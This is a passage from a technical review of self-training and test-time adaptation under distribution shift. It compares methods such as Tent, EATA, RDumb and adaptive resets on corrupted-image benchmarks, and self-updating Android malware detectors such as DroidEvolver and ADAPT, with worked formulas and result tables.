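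Here ε₀ is the initial error, Δ is the average distance between consecutive distributions, and n is the number of inputs per step. O hides constant factors, and Õ also hides logarithms. TΔ is the total length of the path from the old distribution to the final one. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give the same bound and use it to design an algorithm.

The assumptions also changed:

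| | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Ramp loss | Any loss that changes at a limited rate |
| Classifier | Linear, with limited weights | Any whose output changes at a limited rate |
| Distance | Longest move within a class | Any p-Wasserstein distance, including the average move |
| Class proportions | Fixed | Can change, which adds to the distance |
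| Longest step allowed | Less than the margin | No limit |

The new distance covers inputs and labels together. With p = 1, it is the average distance moved in turning one distribution into the other, and larger values of p give more weight to long moves. A single outlier can make the Wasserstein-infinity distance huge while hardly affecting the p = 1 distance.

Wang and colleagues call their result an exponential improvement, which is true of how the bound grows with T, but their bound is not always the better one. In the two-feature example, the initial loss is zero, so the older bound correctly stays at zero if data are unlimited. Each step in that example has length 2/3, which by their formula can raise the loss of a fixed classifier by as much as 0.94, so two steps already allow a loss above 1.

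A larger problem is that the bound doesn't explain why self-training should beat the static model. The proof starts from a lemma that any fixed classifier's losses on two distributions differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. The lemma therefore also bounds the static model's loss, without the T/√n term for errors in fitting pseudo-labels. When the path is short enough for the bound to be useful, the static model has a similar guarantee.

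Path length does not explain the failure on mixing drift either. Replacing 5% of the digits at each step gives the shortest possible path between the first and last distributions when distance is measured by the average move, so the bound for mixing drift is at least as good as the one for steady rotation. In the experiments, however, gradual self-training scored 33.5% on mixing drift and 87.9% on steady rotation. The older theory, which sets a strict limit on the longest move, explains this difference much better.

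The newer bound is more useful for choosing the number of steps. Using more steps makes each one shorter, but every round of pseudo-labelling adds error. On four datasets, including the portraits and the digits, Wang and colleagues found that the final error fell and then rose as they added steps. Finding the best number this way requires labels from the final distribution.

### Newer methods on the same data

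Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* that real intermediate data are often unavailable or of little help. GOAT, an algorithm by He and colleagues, addresses this by generating intermediate data. It pairs old inputs with new ones so that paired inputs are as close together as possible overall, then creates artificial inputs along the straight line joining each pair. It works with features extracted by a network and assumes that the labelling rule for those features never changes. If it pairs inputs from different classes, the artificial inputs lead from one class to the other.

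*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) smooths the transition between periods by training the model on batches from two neighbouring periods at once. The weight of the newer period rises from 0 to 1 in small increments, and the model updates its pseudo-labels during training.

FlowGDA moves the features instead. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the direction in which features move from one period to the next. They also move the original labelled examples along the path and check that the original classifier still labels them correctly. Removing this check lowered accuracy on the portraits by 2.8 points, more than removing any other component.

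| Reported accuracy (%) | Portraits | Rotating digits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| GOAT | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| Dynamic weighting | 87.1 | 97.6 |
| FlowGDA | 87.6 | 97.0 |

These gains are probably smaller than they look. The figures for gradual self-training match those from Kumar and colleagues' runs with an unregularised starting network, but their main experiment gave 83.8% and 87.9%. The digits in the dynamic-weighting test rotated to 45 degrees instead of 60, which makes the task easier. On the portraits, a more detailed table in that paper gives at most 86.1%.

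The rising weight may contribute little on the portraits. In a test with only the first and last periods, it gave 85.3% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a weight fixed at one half. On the digits, the difference was four points. Intermediate periods also mattered much less for the portraits than for the digits. Adding four of them raised the accuracy of dynamic weighting from about 84–85% to 85–86% on the portraits and from about 82–84% to 97% on the digits.

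Both newer methods still need the data to change gradually. Wang, Cao and colleagues warn that their method may fail under abrupt changes and that its weighting schedule needs careful tuning. Huang and colleagues add that severe label shift, or a change in how the classes look, can weaken the check against the original labels. The later section on Android malware applies the theory of gradual self-training to drift caused by an adversary.

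### Training too long in each round

Even without drift, repeated self-training can go wrong if the model fits its pseudo-labels too closely. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Sanders, Henter and colleagues, August 2026) gives a clear example. It uses a fixed collection of recordings, so it is evidence about repeated self-training but not about adapting to drift.

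The model learns to speak a sentence with emphasis on chosen words. In one setting, only 1% of the training data had labels marking the emphasised words. The model first trained on this 1%, then inferred pseudo-labels for the remaining recordings by searching for the labels that best explained each one. It trained on the true labels and pseudo-labels together, inferred the pseudo-labels again, and repeated the cycle.

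Sanders and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data in each round. With 50 passes, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels on held-out recordings fell from about 0.45 to 0.24, but it stayed stable with 3 or 10. When the labels marked the speaker's emotion instead, 50 passes per round made the pseudo-labels worse than the first model's, whatever the share of true labels, even though the true labels stayed in the training data throughout.

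Kumar and colleagues' proof that errors grow only linearly without drift doesn't help decide how long to train in each round, because it assumes a linear model that always fits its pseudo-labels as well as possible. Large networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so stopping early can limit the damage. The right stopping point varies, though, and training on the portraits for 30 passes per round instead of 20 did no harm.

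Self-training helped most when a small but not tiny share of the true labels was available. With 1% of the emotion labels, F1 rose from about 0.33 to 0.40. With 0.5% it stayed flat, and with 20% repeated rounds brought no benefit. Sanders and colleagues chose the best round by checking the pseudo-labels against true labels on held-out recordings, which is impossible on a stream where no new labels arrive.

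## Image classifiers that update themselves on every batch

Gradual self-training collects thousands of inputs before each round of retraining, while test-time adaptation uses one small batch per round, often of 64 images. The model labels the images, adjusts itself using them, and moves on to the next batch. It receives no true labels, processes each image once, and has no access to its original training data, which may be private or too large to distribute.

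A typical case is a driving system trained on clear daylight scenes that then encounters fog, snow and glare. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) surveys the field but covers only covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. For example, fog distorts the features a model uses to recognize a car, so the model may misclassify it. The survey names two risks of adapting for a long time, self-reinforcing error and catastrophic forgetting.

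### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest method involves no learning. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x to

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A static model keeps the μ and σ of its training data, while the adapted model recomputes them from each new batch.

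Suppose a signal had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes these to 3 and 0.5. An image one standard deviation below the foggy average has x = 2.5. Normalizing with the training statistics gives (x − μ)/σ = 0.5, so the later layers receive an above-average value. Normalizing with the foggy statistics gives −1, the same as for a comparable image in clear weather.

Nothing carries over from one batch to the next, so mistakes can't build up. But the method needs batches large enough to estimate μ and σ, with a normal mix of classes.

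### Tent: training for confidence

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the statistics as above, then also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to make the model's predictions more confident. It keeps the other parameters fixed because they are the only remaining record of the training data.

It measures confidence by entropy. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of its prediction is

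H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

A prediction's entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C classes are equally probable. Tent predicts the labels for each batch, then takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy, so the step affects only later batches.

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the entropy H is 0.90. The gradient of H with respect to the raw score of class c is −p_c(ln p_c + H). A gradient descent step of size 1 on the scores raises the first by 0.23 and lowers the others by 0.09 and 0.14. The probabilities become 68%, 24% and 8%, and the entropy falls to 0.81. Tent changes the scores only indirectly, through γ and β, but in the same direction. If the second class is correct, the step makes the prediction worse.

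Tent is a kind of self-training in which the class the model rates most likely serves as the pseudo-label. It relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted photographs. It can fail when most predictions are wrong. When they adapted a classifier trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

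The main tests used standard photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, the static model had an error of 40.8% at the highest severity. Recomputing the statistics produced most of the improvement, lowering the error to 17.3%, and Tent's learning step lowered it further to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, Tent had an error of 44.0% averaged over all severities, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone.

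### Three sets of safeguards

These tests adapted the model to one corruption at a time, starting from the original weights each time. When Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent through the corruptions of ImageNet-C without restarting, its accuracy fell rapidly towards zero after the first three. Their method, EATA, adds three safeguards:

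- It skips images whose predictions have an entropy above 0.4 · ln C, which is 2.76 for 1,000 classes. Among the rest, it gives more weight to lower entropy.
- It skips images whose predictions are too similar to the running average of earlier ones, since these add little new information.
- It adds a penalty, Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², for moving each parameter θᵢ away from its original value θᵢ⁰. The weight ωᵢ is larger for parameters that strongly affect predictions on ordinary images.

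The penalty requires a few hundred unlabelled images that resemble the training data. Without the penalty, the method is called ETA. On images with strong random noise, ETA and EATA had an error of 65%, compared with 72% for Tent. EATA also stayed accurate when it was run on all 15 corruptions one after another without a restart.

CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), trains the adapting model on pseudo-labels from a teacher, a second model whose weights are a running average of the adapting model's. The pseudo-labels can be averages of the teacher's predictions on several altered copies of an image. CoTTA updates all the weights but restores a small random share of them to their original values at every step. If that share is 0.1%, about 63% of the weights will have been restored at least once after 1,000 steps.

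*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAR. It keeps EATA's entropy filter and looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the entropy much, so that one bad update does less damage. It also restores the original model when the average entropy falls suspiciously low. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes a successor that adds penalties on the network's internal features, because these can collapse just as its outputs can.

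### How a model collapses

"Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World", which introduced SAR, reports a test of Tent on images with random noise, using a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The model remained stable under moderate noise but came to assign every image to a single class under the strongest noise. The gradient suddenly grew as this collapse began, then shrank almost to zero.

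The entropy formula helps explain this sequence:

1. Heavy noise causes the model to assign many different images to the same wrong class, some of them with fair confidence.
2. These mistakes have a large influence on the update. With two classes, the gradient on an image's score has size p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the leading class. It is 0.05 at p = 0.55, peaks at 0.22 near p = 0.82, and falls back to 0.05 at p = 0.99. A fairly confident mistake therefore outweighs several uncertain predictions that happen to be right.
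3. All images share γ and β, so a step that favours the wrong class for some images can also raise its score for others. The next batch then contains more images that pull the same way.
4. Eventually nearly every image gets the same class with near certainty. The gradient is now close to zero, so further training doesn't undo the damage.

The loss keeps falling as the model collapses to predicting the same class for every image. A collapsed model has an entropy close to 0, as a perfect classifier would, but with 1,000 equally common classes its accuracy is 0.1%. Wang and colleagues had noted that a model can trivially minimise the entropy of a single prediction by putting all the probability on the most likely class. They expected training on whole batches with shared parameters to prevent this, but a model can also minimise the average entropy over a batch by confidently giving every image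 the same class.

Collapse can happen even in a small model on a fixed distribution. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with two clouds of points, one normalisation layer and a linear classifier. They added noise in a direction that carries little information about the class, and kept the distribution the same throughout. With weak noise, Tent improved the classifier and the improvement lasted. With strong noise, the classifier improved at first, then began using the noise to make confident predictions, and its accuracy fell. In both this model and a real network, γ kept growing long after the collapse. In the real network, this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it would make a poor warning sign.

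### Streams of 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues suspected that existing tests were too short to expose collapse. The usual test joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into a stream of 750,000 images, with abrupt changes and large differences in difficulty between corruptions. They built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run, or about 117,000 batches.

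Each image has two corruptions. Over the stream, one fades in small steps while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain, and then a third replaces the first. The difficulty stays constant because the streams follow paths along which a static ResNet-50's accuracy, measured on 463 million corrupted images, barely changes. That accuracy stays near 34% on the easy streams, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones. Each difficulty level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds and three orders of corruptions.

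The RDumb paper defines collapse as scoring below the static model, which is broader than predicting a single class. Its method, RDumb, is ETA with the original weights restored after every 1,000 batches.

| Accuracy (%) | Shorter stream | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
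| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the shorter stream, CoTTA and ETA looked like large improvements on the static model. On the longer streams, CoTTA did worse than the static model at all three levels, and ETA did worse at two. Of the methods that learn, only EATA and RDumb consistently beat recomputed statistics.

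Resets work because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A model that restarts every 1,000 batches therefore spends most of its time near peak accuracy. EATA's penalty also restrains the model but slows useful adaptation, which is probably why EATA did worse than ETA on the shorter stream.

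### Resetting when predictions concentrate

Resetting the model on a fixed schedule discards good updates along with bad ones. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every stream. It also reports that accuracy declines over long runs in newer teacher-student methods, and on shifts other than image corruptions.

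In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (March 2026), Lim, Hwang and Lee measured how fixed resets affected ETA's accuracy on a hard stream. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.5 points, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover.

Their alternative resets the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch, it averages the raw scores over all images, converts the averages to probabilities p̂_c, and computes

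concentration = Σ p̂_c · ln p̂_c

With 1,000 classes, the concentration is −6.9 when the probability is evenly spread, −2.3 when ten classes share it equally, and 0 when one class has it all. The method resets the model when the concentration exceeds a threshold, which is the concentration's moving average. After a reset, the threshold returns to its starting value of −6.2, equivalent to an even spread over 500 classes. It then moves more slowly the more often the adapted model disagrees with the original one.

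The reset restores only the layers nearest the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to start. It restores at least half the layers, and more if the concentration is far above the threshold. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards their average values from before earlier resets. With this scheme, 38% of resets still lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches.

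Lim and colleagues tested it with ETA and with ROID, from *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023). After each update, ROID blends some of the original weights into the current ones, which works like a small continuous reset. It also favours images with unusual predictions and corrects its outputs for changing class proportions (see the section on label shift).

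| ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, fixed resets (RDumb) | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, adaptive resets | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, fixed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Fixed resets helped ETA a lot but slightly hurt ROID on the easier streams. Adaptive resets helped both methods at every difficulty level, especially on the hard streams, where the best method still misclassified more than three-quarters of the images.

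Much of the gain came from not resetting the early layers. On one hard run with ROID, adaptive resets of the whole network gave 16.0% accuracy. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 20.8%, and varying the share of layers reset gave 21.4%.

Concentrated predictions don't always mean collapse. If a wildlife camera films a herd of zebras for an hour, a good classifier will predict "zebra" almost every time. A collapsed classifier that predicts "zebra" for every image would produce the same concentration. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two cases without labels. On the hard streams, concentration had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, but the classes there are equally common, so strong concentration is always a fault.

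They answer that if the data stay skewed for a long time, the moving average rises too and the resets stop. They add that a needless reset triggered by a sudden run of one class may still help, because training on that batch would have biased the model. In one test, a lower threshold caused more needless resets and improved accuracy. In another, the method scored 49.1% when images of the same class tended to arrive together, compared with 49.5% when the order was random. So the ambiguity did little harm in these tests, where a mistaken reset erases only some recent learning. It would matter more if the signal were used to decide whether to trust the classifier's answers.

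### Starting from a stronger model

All of these figures are for a ResNet-50, the model used to set the difficulty of CCC. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, classify corrupted images much more accurately, even without adaptation. Lim and colleagues repeated the tests with ViT-B-16, a common vision transformer.

| ViT-B-16, accuracy (%) | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|
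| Static model | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ETA | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| ETA, fixed resets | 60.0 | 50.5 | 23.3 |
| REM | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| ROID, fixed resets | 60.6 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

The static transformer beat every adapted ResNet-50 on the easy streams. On the medium ones, it came within about a point of ROID with adaptive resets. If it is feasible to run a larger network, replacing the model may therefore work as well as adapting the old one, without the risk of collapse.

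The best-balanced form of adaptation still improved the transformer by 7 to 13 points, but a stronger static model is harder to beat. ETA beat the static ResNet-50 on the easy and medium streams but lost to the static transformer at all three difficulty levels. REM, a method from 2025, was the most accurate on the easier streams but fell below the static model on the hard ones. In earlier tests by Press and colleagues, EATA scored 38.5% with a ViT on the medium streams, against 42.0% for the static model. Resetting the model doesn't always keep it more accurate than the static one either. With Swin, another transformer, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard streams, against 9.3% for the static model.

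### A study that found no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (August 2026) got a more favourable result on CIFAR-10-C in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They tested recomputed statistics, Tent and their own version of EATA on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, starting from a fresh model each time.

On average, the static model classified 73.5% of images correctly. Recomputing the statistics added 12.2 percentage points, EATA 12.3 and Tent 13.3. The gains were largest where the static model was least accurate. On the hardest combination, severe impulse noise (random black and white pixels), Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%, and recomputing the statistics alone raised it to 64%.

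Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 combinations, and each of the other methods did so in seven. These combinations involved mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the static model was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small. For the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Tent and 0.8 with recomputed statistics.

EATA's learning step had almost no effect, as its accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics by an average of only 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filters left too few images to learn from, and their settings make this very likely. One filter skipped any image whose prediction had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of predictions. If that average is evenly spread over C classes, every prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√C to it. This minimum is 0.03 for 1,000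 classes but 0.32 for ten, so the filter would reject essentially every image in CIFAR-10-C.

Niu and colleagues' paper on EATA uses a setting of 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. It uses a penalty weight of 2,000 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10, and the 2026 study used 2,000. In the original tests on CIFAR-10-C, EATA learned from about 8,150 of every 10,000 images and did slightly better than Tent, so the inactivity probably comes from the settings rather than from EATA itself.

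Guha Majumdar and Saha tested for collapse by running each method through 256 batches of severely corrupted images without resetting it, and no method's accuracy declined. Tent's accuracy on random noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions.

This is consistent with the long-stream results. A CCC run has more than 450 times as many batches, and RDumb would not yet have reset by batch 256. ETA was near its best after about 200 batches on ImageNet corruptions, so a test of this length could end before any decline became visible.

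The benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as length. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without it collapsing, so they argued for tests on the scale of ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C has ten classes, and a static model is right more than half the time even at the highest severity, so most of the predictions that Tent reinforces are correct. On the hard CCC streams, nearly all of the static model's predictions are wrong.

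### Class order and batch size

Benchmarks usually shuffle their images, but a real camera may film one kind of object for minutes at a time. This is a problem for batch normalisation, because subtracting the mean of a batch that contains only dogs removes much of what the dogs have in common, which the classifier needs to recognise them. If the batch is a single image, its statistics describe only that image.

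Niu and colleagues compared networks with different normalisation layers in their tests of SAR. Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. The figures are averages over 15 severe corruptions.

| Accuracy (%) | Static model | Tent, images in class order | SAR, images in class order | Tent, one image per batch | SAR, one image per batch |
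|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 2.1 | – | 0.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 21.5 | 34.5 |
| ViT, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 47.7 | 56.3 |

With batch normalisation, Tent's accuracy fell to chance when images arrived one at a time. The other two networks did much better on average, but Tent still failed on some corruptions. When images arrived sorted by class, Tent with the transformer scored 76% on changes in brightness but 1.4% on one kind of noise. SAR avoided most of these failures. Its rule for restoring the original model made a difference on only two corruptions, snow and frost, where it raised the transformer's accuracy from about 20% to nearly 50%.

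Mixed conditions can also cause failure. When all 15 corruptions arrived in random order, Tent scored 16.5% with the transformer, compared with 29.9% for the static model and 57.1% for SAR.

A classifier that must label images one at a time can still adapt on a window of recent ones. On severe random noise, ETA scored 0.1% with single images and 32.4% with a window of 64. Larger batches don't always help Tent. In the CIFAR-10-C study, its average accuracy was 83.8% with batches of 32, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates for the same number of images.

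### Settings chosen with labels

Here too, researchers used labels to choose settings, though how much this matters depends on the method. Press and colleagues chose RDumb's reset interval using four corruption types that they kept out of the main tests. Accuracy on those four types was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so a rough guess would have been good enough.

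The choice of weight for EATA's penalty mattered more. The best weight on the same four corruptions was 100, but on the hard CCC streams it gave 3.8% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for the default of 2,000. Labels from one stream therefore led to a poor choice for another. Details of the code may matter as much. Lim and colleagues also ran EATA on the hard streams and got 0.8%. Press and colleagues had changed EATA to estimate which parameters are important from the first 2,000 images of the stream instead of from clean photographs, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap.

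Labels that arrive late could at least show that a classifier had collapsed. The section on photographs and satellite images compares adaptation methods when labels are delayed.

Lim and colleagues tuned their adaptive resets on 5% of a hard CCC stream, or roughly 375,000 labelled images. This stream had the same speed and random seed as one of the nine test runs. They then used the same settings on every dataset, and small changes to the settings had little effect. But switching from the ResNet-50 to the transformer required changing three settings by factors of 150 to 1,000.

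They also compared several formulas for how quickly the threshold should move. One did at least as well as the formula they chose on the easy stream (51.5%) and the medium stream (42.4%), but scored only 0.3% on the hard stream. An engineer with labels only for the easier streams could reasonably have picked it.

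## Android malware: pseudo-labels against an adversary

Malware developers change their software to get past detectors, whereas fog doesn't change in response to an image classifier. An Android malware detector typically examines an app without running it and lists features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A classifier trained on labelled apps then predicts whether the app is malicious.

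The usual measure of performance is F1. If TP is the number of malicious apps the detector catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of benign apps it wrongly flags, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) reports that Android detectors can reach an F1 of 99% without drift. Some of the detectors in this section score below 50% when the data drifts.

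### Why malware drifts and labels lag

Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, traces the drift to malware authors who try to avoid detection. They disguise their code, compress or encrypt it, and try new kinds of attack. Benign apps also change as Android gains new functions, but their developers have no reason to hide from a detector. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder (2026) distinguish three kinds of change: new families of related malware, new variants within a family, and shifts in the mix of apps.

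Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) show this difference between the classes in *ADAPT*, which introduces the main method in this section. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on apps from 2019. On apps from July 2020 to December 2021, it missed 66% of the malware but flagged less than 1% of the benign apps. They also found that detectors were less confident when predicting malware. That is weaker evidence of drift, because malware made up less than a tenth of the training data and classifiers are often less sure about rare classes.

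In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined what changes in Android apps over time. Between early 2015 and the end of 2021, the number of distinct features in their collection of apps grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. Yet a detector retrained every month on true labels did as well with 20,000 features chosen in early 2015 as with features reselected each month. Most of the harmful drift was therefore in how apps used features already present in early 2015, and a detector could relearn that if it had labels.

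But labels are slow to arrive. Automated analysis runs each suspicious app in an isolated environment, and there are so many apps that queues form. Human analysts can check even fewer. Self-training is meant to keep the detector up to date in the meantime.

### DroidEvolver

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, proposed a detector that updates itself without any human involvement. It uses a pool of five linear models, each trained by a different algorithm on the same labelled apps. Xu (2018), in *Advanced malware detection for android platform*, describes what happens when a new app arrives:

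1. For each model, DroidEvolver measures how far the app lies from the decision boundary, and compares this with the distances of earlier apps that the model put in the same class.
2. If the app is unusually close to the boundary or unusually far from it, DroidEvolver treats that model as ageing.
3. The other models take a weighted vote, which serves as both the verdict on the app and its pseudo-label.
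4. The ageing models train on the app with this pseudo-label and add any features that are new to them. If all five models are ageing, they all vote, but none is updated.

Xu expected that models trained by different algorithms would seldom become outdated at the same time. But they all learned from the same apps, so a new kind of malware may fool most of them at once. When that happens, DroidEvolver uses the majority's wrong labels to update the models it had correctly identified as outdated.

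DroidEvolver's first results were very good. Its only labelled data were 6,286 apps from 2011, and its F1 of 95.27% fell by an average of 1.06% a year over the next five years. But about half the apps in the dataset were malicious (34,722, against 33,294 benign ones), and malware is much rarer than that in practice. Xu had also left out any malicious app that fewer than 15 antivirus programs flagged, which probably removed many of the difficult cases.

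When malware is rarer, self-training uses a larger share of wrong malware pseudo-labels. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. If half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 475 malicious apps and 25 benign ones, so 5% of its malware pseudo-labels are wrong and its F1 is 95%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are malicious, it flags 95 malicious apps and 45 benign ones. Then 32% of its malware pseudo-labels are wrong and its F1 is 79%, although the detector is the same and nothing has drifted.

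### The re-examination

In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested DroidEvolver with realistic proportions of malware. Alam and colleagues summarise the result as a sudden, severe drop in performance caused by self-reinforcing errors, which malware researchers call self-poisoning. Kan and colleagues then built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, with a new way of generating pseudo-labels and smaller changes to the voting and to the store of earlier apps. This delayed the failure, but performance still declined rapidly after a short period on pseudo-labels alone.

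Chen and colleagues ran the original DroidEvolver on apps from 2015 and 2016, with nine benign apps for every malicious one. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 with pseudo-labels and above 0.8 with true labels, and the pseudo-labels began lowering the score in the first month of testing. These tests used different apps and features from the original evaluation, so they are not an exact replication. But even with true labels, the score was well below 95%, so wrong pseudo-labels explain only part of the difference from the original results.

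In the same tests, adding new features helped with pseudo-labels but made almost no difference with true labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that new features may be useful when labels are unreliable, though they ask for more work before anyone relies on this.

### How ADAPT works

ADAPT starts with a detector trained on labelled apps and updates it once a month. It works with several kinds of model, including neural networks and two methods based on decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. Each update has four steps.

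**Choosing pseudo-labels.** The current model classifies the month's apps, and ADAPT keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold, which differs by class. For XGBoost on one of the Android datasets, the base thresholds were 0.97 for benign apps and 0.70 for malware. An app with a 75% probability of being malicious would therefore enter the training data as malware, but one with a 75% probability of being benign would be left out.

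Alam and colleagues justify this difference by the developers' motives. Malware developers may imitate benign apps, so a moderately confident benign prediction is risky. Developers of benign apps don't try to make them look malicious, and an app predicted to be malware with low confidence may be the new malware that the detector needs to learn. However, benign apps are so numerous that mislabeling even a small share of them can add many wrong labels to the malware class.

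The thresholds also move with the model's average confidence. If μ is the average confidence of this month's malware predictions and τ the previous threshold, the new threshold is

τ_new = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

With λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.70, an average confidence of 0.80 gives a threshold of 0.72, and an average of 0.65 gives 0.69. Drift that makes the model less confident about malware therefore lowers the threshold, which lets more of the drifted malware into the pseudo-labeled set but also lets in more wrong labels.

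ADAPT augments its training data by replacing some of an app's features with values from other apps of the same class. It keeps an altered example only if the current model still gives it the original label. This check can't detect a pseudo-label that was wrong to begin with, because the same model produced it. The altered features also may not describe an app that could run.

ADAPT uses mixup, which blends pairs of examples along with their labels. A blend of 80% of a malicious app and 20% of a benign one has a target of 0.8 instead of 1. Training on such targets discourages extreme predictions and improves calibration, so an app that just meets a confidence threshold of 0.97 has closer to a 97% chance of being labeled correctly. XGBoost was clearly overconfident without augmentation or mixup. Augmentation reduced the overconfidence, and mixup reduced it further. Random forests can't train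 on fractional labels, so their blends take the label of the app that contributes more.

**Retraining.** The new training set combines the original labelled apps, this month's pseudo-labelled apps, and the augmented and blended examples. Tree-based models train from scratch, while neural networks continue from their current weights.

Alam and colleagues support the method by extending Kumar and colleagues' theory of self-training in small steps so that malware can move further than benign apps at each step. The theory suits new variants of a family better than new families, which may have no close relatives in last month's data. It also assumes constant class proportions, but in one of the Android datasets malware fell from 9% of the training apps to 4% of the test apps.

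### Results without new labels

The two Android datasets, Drebin and APIGraph, are named after the features they use. Drebin covers 2019 to 2021 and has 16,978 features. APIGraph covers 2012 to 2018 and groups system functions with similar meanings, which leaves 1,159 features that are less sensitive to drift. In both datasets, the first year was used as labelled training data, the next six months for choosing settings, and the remaining months for testing.

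The other tests used two sets of Windows files, BODMAS and EMBER, and a set of PDF files. The last column of the table gives the results for what Alam and colleagues call the Oracle, which is retrained on true labels without augmentation or mixup.

| F1 (%) | Static model | ADAPT | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 40.9 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| APIGraph, XGBoost | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
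| APIGraph, neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| BODMAS, XGBoost | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER, XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF, random forest | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

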